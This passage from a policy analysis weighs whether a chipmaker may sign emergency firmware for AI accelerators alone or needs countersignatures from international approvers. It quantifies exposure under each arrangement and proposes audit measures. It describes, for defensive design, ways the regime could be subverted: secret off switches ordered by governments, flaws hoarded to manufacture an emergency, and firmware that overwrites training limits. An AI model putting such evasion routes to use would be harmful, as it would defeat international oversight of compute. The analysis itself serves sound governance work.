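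Microsoft responded by suspending the accounts and blocking the drivers. According to SC Media, security companies reported the first group on 19 October 2022, and Microsoft revoked the certificates 55 days later, on 13 December. Microsoft also blocked the larger group that Sophos found in July 2023 and confirmed that attackers had used drivers it had certified.

Stricter checks on accounts can also lock out honest developers. Tech Jacks Solutions reports that an automated check at Microsoft suspended the developer accounts for WireGuard, which encrypts network connections, and VeraCrypt, which encrypts disks. The developers reportedly got no notice and could not deliver signed driver updates for Windows. If an oversight body's systems suspended a chipmaker's account during an attack, the chipmaker would need to reach someone who could restore it within the hour.

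### Orders from the chipmaker's government

In February 2016, a US magistrate judge ordered Apple to help the FBI get into the iPhone of one of the attackers in a mass shooting in San Bernardino, California. The phone might erase its data after ten wrong passcodes. The FBI wanted Apple to write and sign a version of the phone's software that lacked this limit and would run only on that phone.

Apple estimated that six to ten employees could write the software in two to four weeks. It argued that the law did not let a court force a company to do this, and that more requests would follow. In March, the government dropped the case because someone outside Apple had helped it open the phone, so no higher court ruled on the dispute.

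The FBI needed Apple because the phone would accept software with Apple's signature alone. If an accelerator always required a countersignature, the chipmaker could truthfully tell its government that it could not change the firmware alone. Chipmaker-only signing would make that untrue for 30 days at a time. The government could also ask for a release that uses per-device signatures to run only on particular chips.

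A foreign state might worry most about a hidden off switch. Petrie, who proposes a design for chips that halt without a licence, estimates that developers could produce a trial version in three months and a sturdier one in six. A firmware update could add it to chips already sold. The design is meant to be public, but a government could order something similar in secret. Comparing the governance module's hash might not reveal the secret version, because the new code could halt the chip from elsewhere in the firmware and leave the agreed rules unchanged.

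Governments can also stop a company from supplying a product. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could access its Fable and Mythos models. The requirement applied worldwide and included Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic disabled both models. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored global access to Fable the next day, according to Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). The government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, according to DW.

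Outsiders had little chance to judge whether there was an emergency, because the government published neither the order nor its reasons. Anthropic said the government was worried about ways around the models' safety controls, which Anthropic considered minor and common to other companies' models. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) concludes that the legal basis was most likely a 2018 law that lets the department privately tell a company it needs a licence. The department has often used that power for chip sales to China, but never so broadly. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not have to.

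The Anthropic order concerned AI models, but a similar one could presumably forbid a chipmaker from sending firmware to certain countries. If it also lasted 18 days, a state with 10,000 vulnerable accelerators would have 180,000 chip-days of extra exposure. Countersigning quickly or letting the chipmaker sign alone would not help, because the state's operators would have no file to install. The threat of such an order might also persuade a chipmaker to sign something it would otherwise refuse to sign.

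A treaty could forbid the chipmaker's government from ordering or blocking an emergency release. The chipmaker could also deliver every signed fix to the oversight body, which would distribute it from servers in several countries so that the chipmaker's government could not easily recall it. But that government could still intervene before delivery, and a treaty does not stop a government that is willing to break it secretly. Foreign operators' best protection against an unwanted release is that they do not have to install it, but they have no comparable protection when a fix they need is withheld.

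### A flaw kept in reserve

A chipmaker could also prepare an emergency in advance. Suppose its engineers find a serious flaw in March and tell nobody. In September, its government wants unreviewed firmware running on foreign accelerators, so the chipmaker announces the flaw, demonstrates an attack and issues an emergency release. The flaw is genuine and the fix works, so the chipmaker's evidence would satisfy any reviewer.

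No chipmaker is known to have kept a flaw secret in order to create an emergency later. The closest well-documented case involves the US National Security Agency, which reportedly used a flaw in Windows for more than five years before telling Microsoft. It told Microsoft only after someone stole its tool for exploiting the flaw. Microsoft released a fix in March 2017, the thieves published the tool in April, and the WannaCry malware used it to spread around the world in May. The agency had kept the flaw secret for spying, not to create an emergency, but it had been able to choose when Microsoft found out.

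The oversight body could require chipmakers to log a hash of every internal report of a serious flaw on the day it arrives. When a chipmaker declared an emergency, it would reveal the report to prove how long it had known about the flaw. If it had known for more than two weeks, the patch would have to go through the fast track, so the chipmaker could not gain the right to sign alone by waiting.

This works only for flaws that someone writes down. An engineer could mention one in conversation, and an intelligence agency would not file a report. An old flaw can also become a real emergency, as PHP's did when someone leaked it. A rule that refused every old flaw would have left PHP's users unprotected, so the penalty should be a quick review rather than refusal of the fix.

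Approvers could make hoarding less useful by looking for flaws themselves. If they ran AI models on the countersigned source code all year, they would probably find some of the flaws a chipmaker was saving. But an approver might also keep its findings secret, like the state Aarne and Petrie worry about, which hides a way around the rules and blocks any change to them. The approvers should run the search jointly, or each should at least record its results where the others can later see when they were found.

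### What an auditor could measure

A single emergency release rarely shows whether someone is abusing the channel, so an auditor would look at a year's releases together. The thresholds below are illustrative.

| Measure | How to count it | When to investigate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of releases sent as emergencies | Emergencies divided by all firmware releases, counting a fix for several branches once | More than 4 a year, or more than a third |
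| Time to ratification | Days from the emergency release to its countersignature | Median above 10 days, or any above 20 |
| Excess code | Lines changed divided by lines in the smallest fix that reviewers can write | Above 3 |
| Renewals | Extensions of an emergency release, plus further emergency releases for the same flaw | More than 1 |
| Chips running unratified code | Chip-days on unratified firmware divided by all chip-days in the year | Above 2% |
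| Age of the flaw | Days from the chipmaker's first report to the emergency | More than 14 without a good explanation |

The first threshold has to allow for bad luck. If real emergencies arrive at random and average two a year, about 5% of years will have five or more. The auditor needs the number of emergency releases as well as their share of all releases, because a chipmaker can lower the share by splitting its ordinary releases into smaller ones. If five of 12 releases are emergencies, the share is 42%, but splitting the other seven into 14 lowers it to 26%.

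To measure excess code, the reviewers would write their own minimal fix after the emergency, perhaps with an AI model, and compare its length with the chipmaker's. If the chipmaker changed 300 lines and the reviewers needed 60, the ratio is 5 and the chipmaker should explain the other 240 lines. A release with a low ratio can still be unsafe, as Compound's tiny bug showed.

An example shows where the 2% threshold comes from. A company with 10,000 chips installs an emergency release on 5% of them a day. If the approvers ratify it on day 10, half the chips are running it by then, and together they have run unratified code for about 25,000 chip-days. That is 0.7% of the year's 3.65 million chip-days, so two such emergencies would stay below the threshold. A release still unratified on day 30 adds about 200,000 chip-days, or 5.5%, enough to cross the threshold by itself.

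Chips can report this by proving which firmware they are running. If an owner claims to have lost some chips, the auditor could count them as running unratified code, which would at least make the owner's figures look worse.

Some of the measures depend on the approvers as much as on the chipmaker. An approver could delay ratification to push the median above ten days, then accuse the chipmaker of abusing the channel. Crossing a threshold should therefore start an investigation, not close the channel automatically. The auditor should also publish how long each approver took. If the investigation finds abuse, the approvers could lower the cap on consecutive emergency releases from two to one.

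### The dispute over having any exception

Opponents of letting the chipmaker sign emergency patches alone argue that this exception defeats the joint veto, because the chipmaker decides when to use it. The other states might not learn that an emergency was false until a forbidden training run had finished. The exception also weakens the chipmaker's best defence against pressure from its own government, which is that it cannot do what the government asks.

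Elem and Talmon's model of emergency powers represents this objection as a "standing centralization cost", which people bear even if nobody ever uses the power. An arrangement's expected cost is this standing cost plus, for each kind of attack, its probability multiplied by the harm it would do. The harm is the time needed to contain the attack multiplied by the damage per unit of time, plus a fixed amount for the disruption the response causes.

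If the disruption is the same either way, an exception is worth having when its annual standing cost is lower than the number of emergencies a year × the damage per day × the days saved per emergency. Suppose the fast track takes one day in nine emergencies out of ten and 30 days in the tenth. Chipmaker-only signing could then save an average of 3.9 days per emergency. With two emergencies a year and $1 million of damage a day, the exception would save $7.8 million a year. An opponent could accept that figure and still object, because the standing cost includes the chance that one state secretly escapes limits meant to prevent a catastrophe, and nobody knows how to estimate that in dollars.

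The argument for an exception is that operators will patch their machines anyway, as Georgia's counties did when they updated their voting machines without waiting for federal approval. An operator of countersigned accelerators might use the flaw to load a repair into memory, and inspectors would struggle to tell that from an attempt to remove the rules. A state might do its most important work on a separate stock of chips that have no rules, or a chipmaker might quietly leave a debugging key in the design. Nobody would log such fixes or count the chips that ran them.

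Cryptocurrency projects have operated both with and without emergency powers. Euler, a lending service, had no immediate override when someone drained $197 million from it in 2023, and recovered the money by negotiating with the attacker. Balancer, an exchange, had let its power to pause some of its funds expire so that nobody could interfere with them. Attackers drained those funds in November 2025, while the team paused newer ones that it still had the power to pause. After a 2016 attack on a fund called The DAO, Ethereum's users agreed to rewrite the network's supposedly unchangeable history to recover the money. MakerDAO had an emergency shutdown but later removed it, which Elem and Talmon link partly to the risk that someone would trigger it maliciously.

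They also collected 52 well-documented emergency actions. Small groups of key holders contained attacks in a median of about 30 minutes, appointed committees took 60 to 90 minutes, and general votes took days or weeks. The committees succeeded more often than the key holders, 54% against 38%. This somewhat supports a fast track with several signers, but the groups dealt with different kinds of attack, and there were only nine committee cases.

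This evidence supports a power to stop things more strongly than a power to install new code. Most of the emergency actions were pauses or freezes, which can be disruptive but do not let anyone rewrite the rules. Chipmaker-only signing lets the chipmaker install new code, so Balancer's experience better supports countersigning off switches in advance than letting the chipmaker sign alone.

Opponents can also reply that unofficial patches would continue under any arrangement, and that an exception adds an official route that reaches every chip at once. The objection is fair, because a malicious release could affect every data centre, while an operator's improvised repair affects only one. But the official route leaves a public record, and operators who can patch legally have less reason to do it illegally.

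Both sides worry that one state will get ahead while the others obey the rules. Aarne and Petrie have a simple model of when that would tempt a state to break an agreement. Keeping to the agreement is worth 1, winning the AI race is worth 1.5, and losing it is worth nothing. An unrestricted race also has a 10% chance of ending in a catastrophe worth nothing to anyone. Breaking the agreement first is then worthwhile only if 1.5 × 0.9 × the chance of winning is greater than 1, so the state needs a chance of winning above 74%. A month of unreviewed firmware could push the chipmaker's home state past that point. A flaw that only one state knows how to exploit could do the same for that state if the others cannot get it fixed.

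Which danger is greater depends mostly on the chip. If a separate guarantee processor enforces the rules and emergency firmware cannot reach it, the home state gains little from the exception, and the case for having one is good. On a GPU whose system processor can overwrite the rules in memory, opponents of the exception are right, because a chipmaker that can sign alone can also remove the training limit. Until that changes, approvers would do better to refuse chipmaker-only signing on such GPUs and work on a fast track that is available at any hour.

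## One urgent fix under three arrangements

Suppose attackers are exploiting a firmware flaw in 100,000 accelerators and the chipmaker finishes a fix on day 0. How long the chips stay open to attack depends on who has to sign the fix and how fast operators install it. The starting values below are invented.

| Assumption | Value |
| --- | --- |
| Chips with the flaw | 100,000, all open to attack from day 0 |
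| Wait for signatures | 21 days for a full review, 2 for the fast track, none if the chipmaker signs alone |
| Installation | Operators patch half of the remaining chips every 7 days after release |
| Quality of the fix | It works the first time |
| Other protection | None, so operators neither turn off the faulty feature nor isolate machines |

### Adding up the exposure

While the fix waits for signatures, all 100,000 chips are unpatched, so a wait of W days adds 100,000 × W chip-days. After release, the number of unpatched chips halves every h days. If h is 7, then 50,000 are left after one week and 25,000 after two. In general, 100,000 × 2^(−t/h) chips are still unpatched t days after release. Adding this up over all later days gives 100,000 × h ÷ ln 2, where ln 2 is about 0.693. The total is therefore:

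**exposure = chips × (W + h ÷ ln 2)**

h ÷ ln 2 is the average time between the release and a chip's update. For a half-life of 7 days, the average is 10.1 days. It is longer than the half-life because the last few chips to update pull it up. *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (Lohn and Jackson, 2022) uses the same curve to model how patches spread.

| Half-life of unpatched chips | Full review | Fast track | Chipmaker alone |
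| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 day | 2.2 million chip-days | 0.34 million | 0.14 million |
| 7 days | 3.1 million | 1.2 million | 1.0 million |
| 30 days | 6.4 million | 4.5 million | 4.3 million |

Chipmaker-only signing gets the fix to each of the 100,000 chips two days sooner than the fast track, which avoids 200,000 chip-days of exposure in every row. That is 58% of the fast track's exposure if the half-life is one day, but only 4% if it is 30 days. The fast track avoids 1.9 million chip-days compared with a full review, so most of the benefit comes from having any quick route.

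Signing causes more than half of the exposure when the signing time, W, is greater than h ÷ ln 2, where h is the installation half-life. That means a half-life under about 14.6 days for a 21-day review, or under 33 hours for a two-day fast track. Once a fast track works, speeding up installation is usually more useful than speeding up signing further. Cutting the half-life from seven days to five would save about 290,000 chip-days, more than would be saved by replacing the fast track with signing by the chipmaker alone.

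### Putting in measured installation times

A seven-day half-life is optimistic. The security company Qualys analysed more than a billion patching records for Verizon's annual report on data breaches. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) reports that 35% of cases in 2025 were still open 28 days after the US agency CISA listed the flaw as exploited, whereas a seven-day half-life would have left 6%. The records are only a rough guide to accelerators, because they cover computers of all kinds and CISA's listing can come well after the patch.

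Operators of AI clusters also update only a few machines at a time, to avoid interrupting long training jobs. Meta (2024) does this with "maintenance trains", which take one small group of servers out of service at a time and apply all pending upgrades. Meta (2025) tests hardware during maintenance such as firmware upgrades, and the tests cover its whole fleet every 45 to 60 days. If a fix spread at that pace, the average chip would wait 22 to 30 days. Meta can also run emergency trains, so an urgent fix would probably spread faster.

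The table replaces the assumed half-life with these figures and two longer ones. Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* gives a median time to patch of 43 days, up from 32 a year earlier. Lohn and Jackson use 100 days, based on older studies.

| Basis for the installation time | Average wait after release | Full review | Fast track | Chipmaker alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Meta's test cycle | about 26 days | 4.7 million | 2.8 million | 2.6 million |
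| 35% open at day 28 (Abbasi) | 27 days | 4.8 million | 2.9 million | 2.7 million |
| Median of 43 days (Tenable) | 62 days | 8.3 million | 6.4 million | 6.2 million |
| Median of 100 days (Lohn and Jackson) | 144 days | 16.5 million | 14.6 million | 14.4 million |

No such oversight body exists, so there are no measured signing times. NIST's validations of cryptographic modules averaged 348 days in early 2026. If an oversight body's full review took that long, exposure would be 35.8 million chip-days even with the seven-day half-life.

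The constant half-life is also too simple, because patching slows down over time. Zafran's *Patches Take Weeks, Exploits Take Hours* reports from the same Verizon data that 60% to 70% of cases are still open after a week, which implies a half-life of 9 to 14 days, while the day-28 figure implies 18 days. An older study of almost 300 companies, cited in *Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)* (2019), found the same pattern. Half of the flaws were gone after 100 days, but it took 392 days to reach three-quarters, instead of the 200 days that a constant half-life would imply.

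According to Abbasi, 9% of cases have no near-term prospect of a fix. In the example, that would be 9,000 chips, which in about 22 days would use up the 200,000 chip-days that chipmaker-only signing saves.

An oversight body could shorten this tail with operating licences. Petrie and Aarne propose that each licence specify the oldest firmware version it allows, so that a chip with older firmware stops. With a 30-day half-life, stopping every unpatched chip 30 days after release would avoid about 2.2 million unpatched chip-days, eleven times as many as letting the chipmaker sign alone. But half the chips would stop that day unless their operators patched faster, and a licence valid for three months would let operators ignore the fix for that long.

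It would help to know what delays operators. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) recommends that organisations set a target time for getting critical patches onto every affected machine, measure themselves against it, and then work out which of their deployment checks are critical and which are only bureaucratic inertia. The same exercise would be useful for the countersignature.

### When skipping the review is worth it

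System administrators have long had to make a similar choice between patching immediately and waiting to see whether the patch is sound. Beattie, Arnold and colleagues (2002) express this choice as an inequality in *Timing the Application of Security Patches for Optimal Uptime*. An administrator should patch once the expected cost of a bad patch, plus the cost of installing it, is no greater than the expected cost of a break-in. The expected cost of a bad patch falls over time as other people try it, while the expected cost of a break-in rises as attack tools spread.

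For chipmaker-only signing, the earlier comparison of damage avoided with standing cost also has to count the harm that a review would have prevented. Skipping the review is worth it if:

**N × d × v > F + A + S ÷ f**

- N × d is the number of chips times the days saved, here 200,000 chip-days.
- v is the expected damage from attacks per unpatched chip per day.
- F is the expected harm from an honest mistake that the fast-track reviewers would have caught.
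- A is the expected harm from a malicious release that they would have caught.
- S is the yearly standing cost of the emergency route, in Elem and Talmon's sense.
- f is the number of emergencies a year.

Suppose attackers break into 0.1% of unpatched chips a day and each break-in costs $10,000. Then v is $10 per chip per day, and signing two days earlier saves $2 million. Suppose also that there is a 3% chance of a mistake that disables every chip for a day. At $2 an hour per chip, F is $144,000. If there is also a 0.1% chance of a malicious release that does $1 billion of harm, A is $1 million. That leaves $856,000 per emergency to cover the standing cost. If S is $2 million a year, chipmaker-only signing pays with three emergencies a year but not with two.

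Lower trust in the chipmaker raises A. If the chance of a malicious release is 0.2% instead of 0.1%, A alone uses up the whole $2 million, and chipmaker-only signing loses money however many emergencies there are, because more emergencies help only if each one is worth handling this way. The answer is very sensitive to this probability, which nobody can measure.

Emergencies may well become more frequent. Beale (2026), in *Security Fix Dynamics*, counted 8,283 fixes for Linux kernel flaws with CVE numbers in the first eleven months of 2026, compared with about 3,000 a year in 2024 and 2025. Most were not emergencies, but they compete with emergency fixes for maintenance time. Because organisations closed more flaws than ever in 2025, Abbasi attributes that year's slower patching to the growing number of flaws.

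Faster exploitation raises v, which favours skipping the review up to a point. The inequality treats every chip-day as equally dangerous, but attackers gain little by breaking into the same chip twice. With the seven-day half-life, the chipmaker's two-day head start protects this many chips that attackers would otherwise have reached:

| Share of unpatched chips that attackers break into each day | Chips saved by signing two days earlier |
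| --- | --- |
| 0.1% | about 200 |
| 1% | 1,800 |
| 10% | 9,200 |
| 50% | 9,400 |
| 90% | 4,100 |

In the last row, attackers reach almost every chip before its operator can install the fix, so the signing procedure hardly matters. Isolating machines would do more good.

### If an approver refuses

The two-day wait applies only if the fast track succeeds. In the earlier example, a quorum of four out of five failed to form within a day in 8% of cases. If the fix went through the 21-day review in those cases, the average wait would be 0.92 × 2 + 0.08 × 21, or about 3.5 days. Chipmaker-only signing would then save 352,000 chip-days instead of 200,000.

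A determined holdout could do far more damage under a unanimity rule. If one approver blocked the fix for 90 days, about the lifetime Aarne and Petrie suggest for a firmware version, exposure would reach 10 million chip-days, three times the exposure under an ordinary full review.

Only unjustified refusals belong on the left of the inequality, though, because the countersignature is meant to delay a release in which the approver has found a hidden rule.

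The approvers could let the chipmaker sign alone, but only after the fast track has failed for two days, so no fix would wait longer than two days. Compared with the fast track by itself, this would save 152,000 chip-days per emergency on average, or 43% of what immediate chipmaker-only signing saves. Operators would install unreviewed firmware in only 8% of emergencies.

That greatly reduces the risk from honest mistakes but not the risk from malice. Approvers are most likely to refuse malicious releases, so these would often end up on the fallback route. The fallback should therefore stay closed while a majority of approvers object to a specific piece of code. The independent witnesses to the public log could enforce this by refusing to sign the log entry.

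If the approvers later refused to ratify the release, 95% of the chips would already be running it by day 30.

### If the fix is faulty

Emergency fixes fail often enough to matter. Beattie and colleagues checked 112 patches from around 1999 to 2001 and found that vendors had revised or withdrawn 20 of them (18%). The median time to announce a fault was 17.5 days, and three of the revised patches were also faulty.

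More recent estimates are lower. *Why Not Fix It Once and for All?* (Qi, Li and Wang, 2026) examined fixes for 25,113 flaws in open-source software. It found 641 incomplete first fixes and 119 that introduced new bugs, about 3% altogether, but could count only cases where the public record listed several patches. Beale cites Li and Paxson's estimate that 7% of security fixes are incomplete and 5% break something else.

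One of the incomplete fixes that Qi and colleagues describe resembles the earlier example of a 256-byte buffer. Linux developers added a check that rejected a number if it was too large, but the code stored the number in a form that could be negative, and a negative number passed the check. The complete fix came 18 days later. NVIDIA has also released an incomplete fix for host software. Trend Micro's *Incomplete NVIDIA Patch to CVE-2024-0132 Exposes AI Infrastructure and Data* reports that NVIDIA's September 2024 fix for the toolkit that gives containers access to GPUs still let a malicious container reach the host's files.

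An incomplete fix leaves even updated chips open to attack, and the correction needs its own signatures. If the fault takes D days to discover, exposure becomes chips × (2W + D + h ÷ ln 2). The next table uses Beattie and colleagues' 17.5 days for D and assumes the chipmaker corrects the fix immediately.

| What happens | Full review | Fast track | Chipmaker alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The fix works | 3.1 million | 1.2 million | 1.0 million |
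| Someone finds the fault 17.5 days after release | 7.0 million | 3.2 million | 2.8 million |
| Reviewers catch the fault before release | 5.2 million | 1.4 million | no review |

If reviewers on the fast track catch the fault, exposure is half what it would be with chipmaker-only signing. But the fast track also delays every fix that was already complete. Let p be the chance that the first fix is incomplete and c the chance that reviewers notice. The average wait for a working fix is 17.5p days if the chipmaker signs alone and 2(1 − p) + p × [4c + 21.5(1 − c)] days on the fast track. The fast track therefore reduces exposure only if p × (17.5c − 2) > 2.

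Catching incomplete fixes would justify a two-day review only if more than 13% of fixes were incomplete and reviewers were perfect, or if 30% were incomplete and reviewers caught half the faults. At a rate of 3% or 7%, it does not justify the review. Even at 18%, reviewers would have to catch three-quarters of the incomplete fixes. The case for the fast track therefore has to rest on catching malicious releases and fixes that crash chips.

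Intel released a fix of the second kind in January 2018. Its update against Spectre, a flaw that could leak data from processors, caused unexpected restarts. Dark Reading's *Intel Says to Stop Applying Problematic Spectre, Meltdown Patch* reports that Intel told customers to stop installing it and wait for a new version. According to *Intel Identifies Cause of Reboot Issue* (Nestor, 2018), computer makers were to go back to the previous year's code in the meantime, which meant going without the Spectre fix.

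Operators can limit this sort of damage without any reviewers by trying the fix on a small number of chips first. In the example, about 9,400 chips get the fix on the first day. If operators instead tried it on 1,000 chips and the crashes appeared within a day, the other 99,000 would be unharmed. Meta releases upgrades in phases and automatically drops those that fail. A trial would not reveal a malicious release that behaved normally for the first few days.

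Short fixes are also safer, which is another reason to keep emergency releases small. Beale found that Linux fixes of one or two lines needed an average of 0.023 follow-up fixes within two years, compared with 0.351 for fixes of 81 to 160 lines.

### Which arrangement suits which conditions

| Conditions | Best arrangement |
| --- | --- |
| The flaw is still secret and nobody is exploiting it | Full review |
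| Attackers are exploiting the flaw and enough approvers can be reached | Fast track |
| Operators take a month or more to install fixes | Fast track, with a deadline for installation |
| Emergency firmware could overwrite the rules | Fast track only, even if it is slow |
| Approvers do not respond, and separate hardware protects the rules | Chipmaker-only signing after two days |
| Attackers are reaching a tenth of the chips each day, and separate hardware protects the rules | Chipmaker-only signing at once, starting with a small trial |
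| Attackers will reach nearly every chip within a day or two | Isolate the machines first, then use the fast track |
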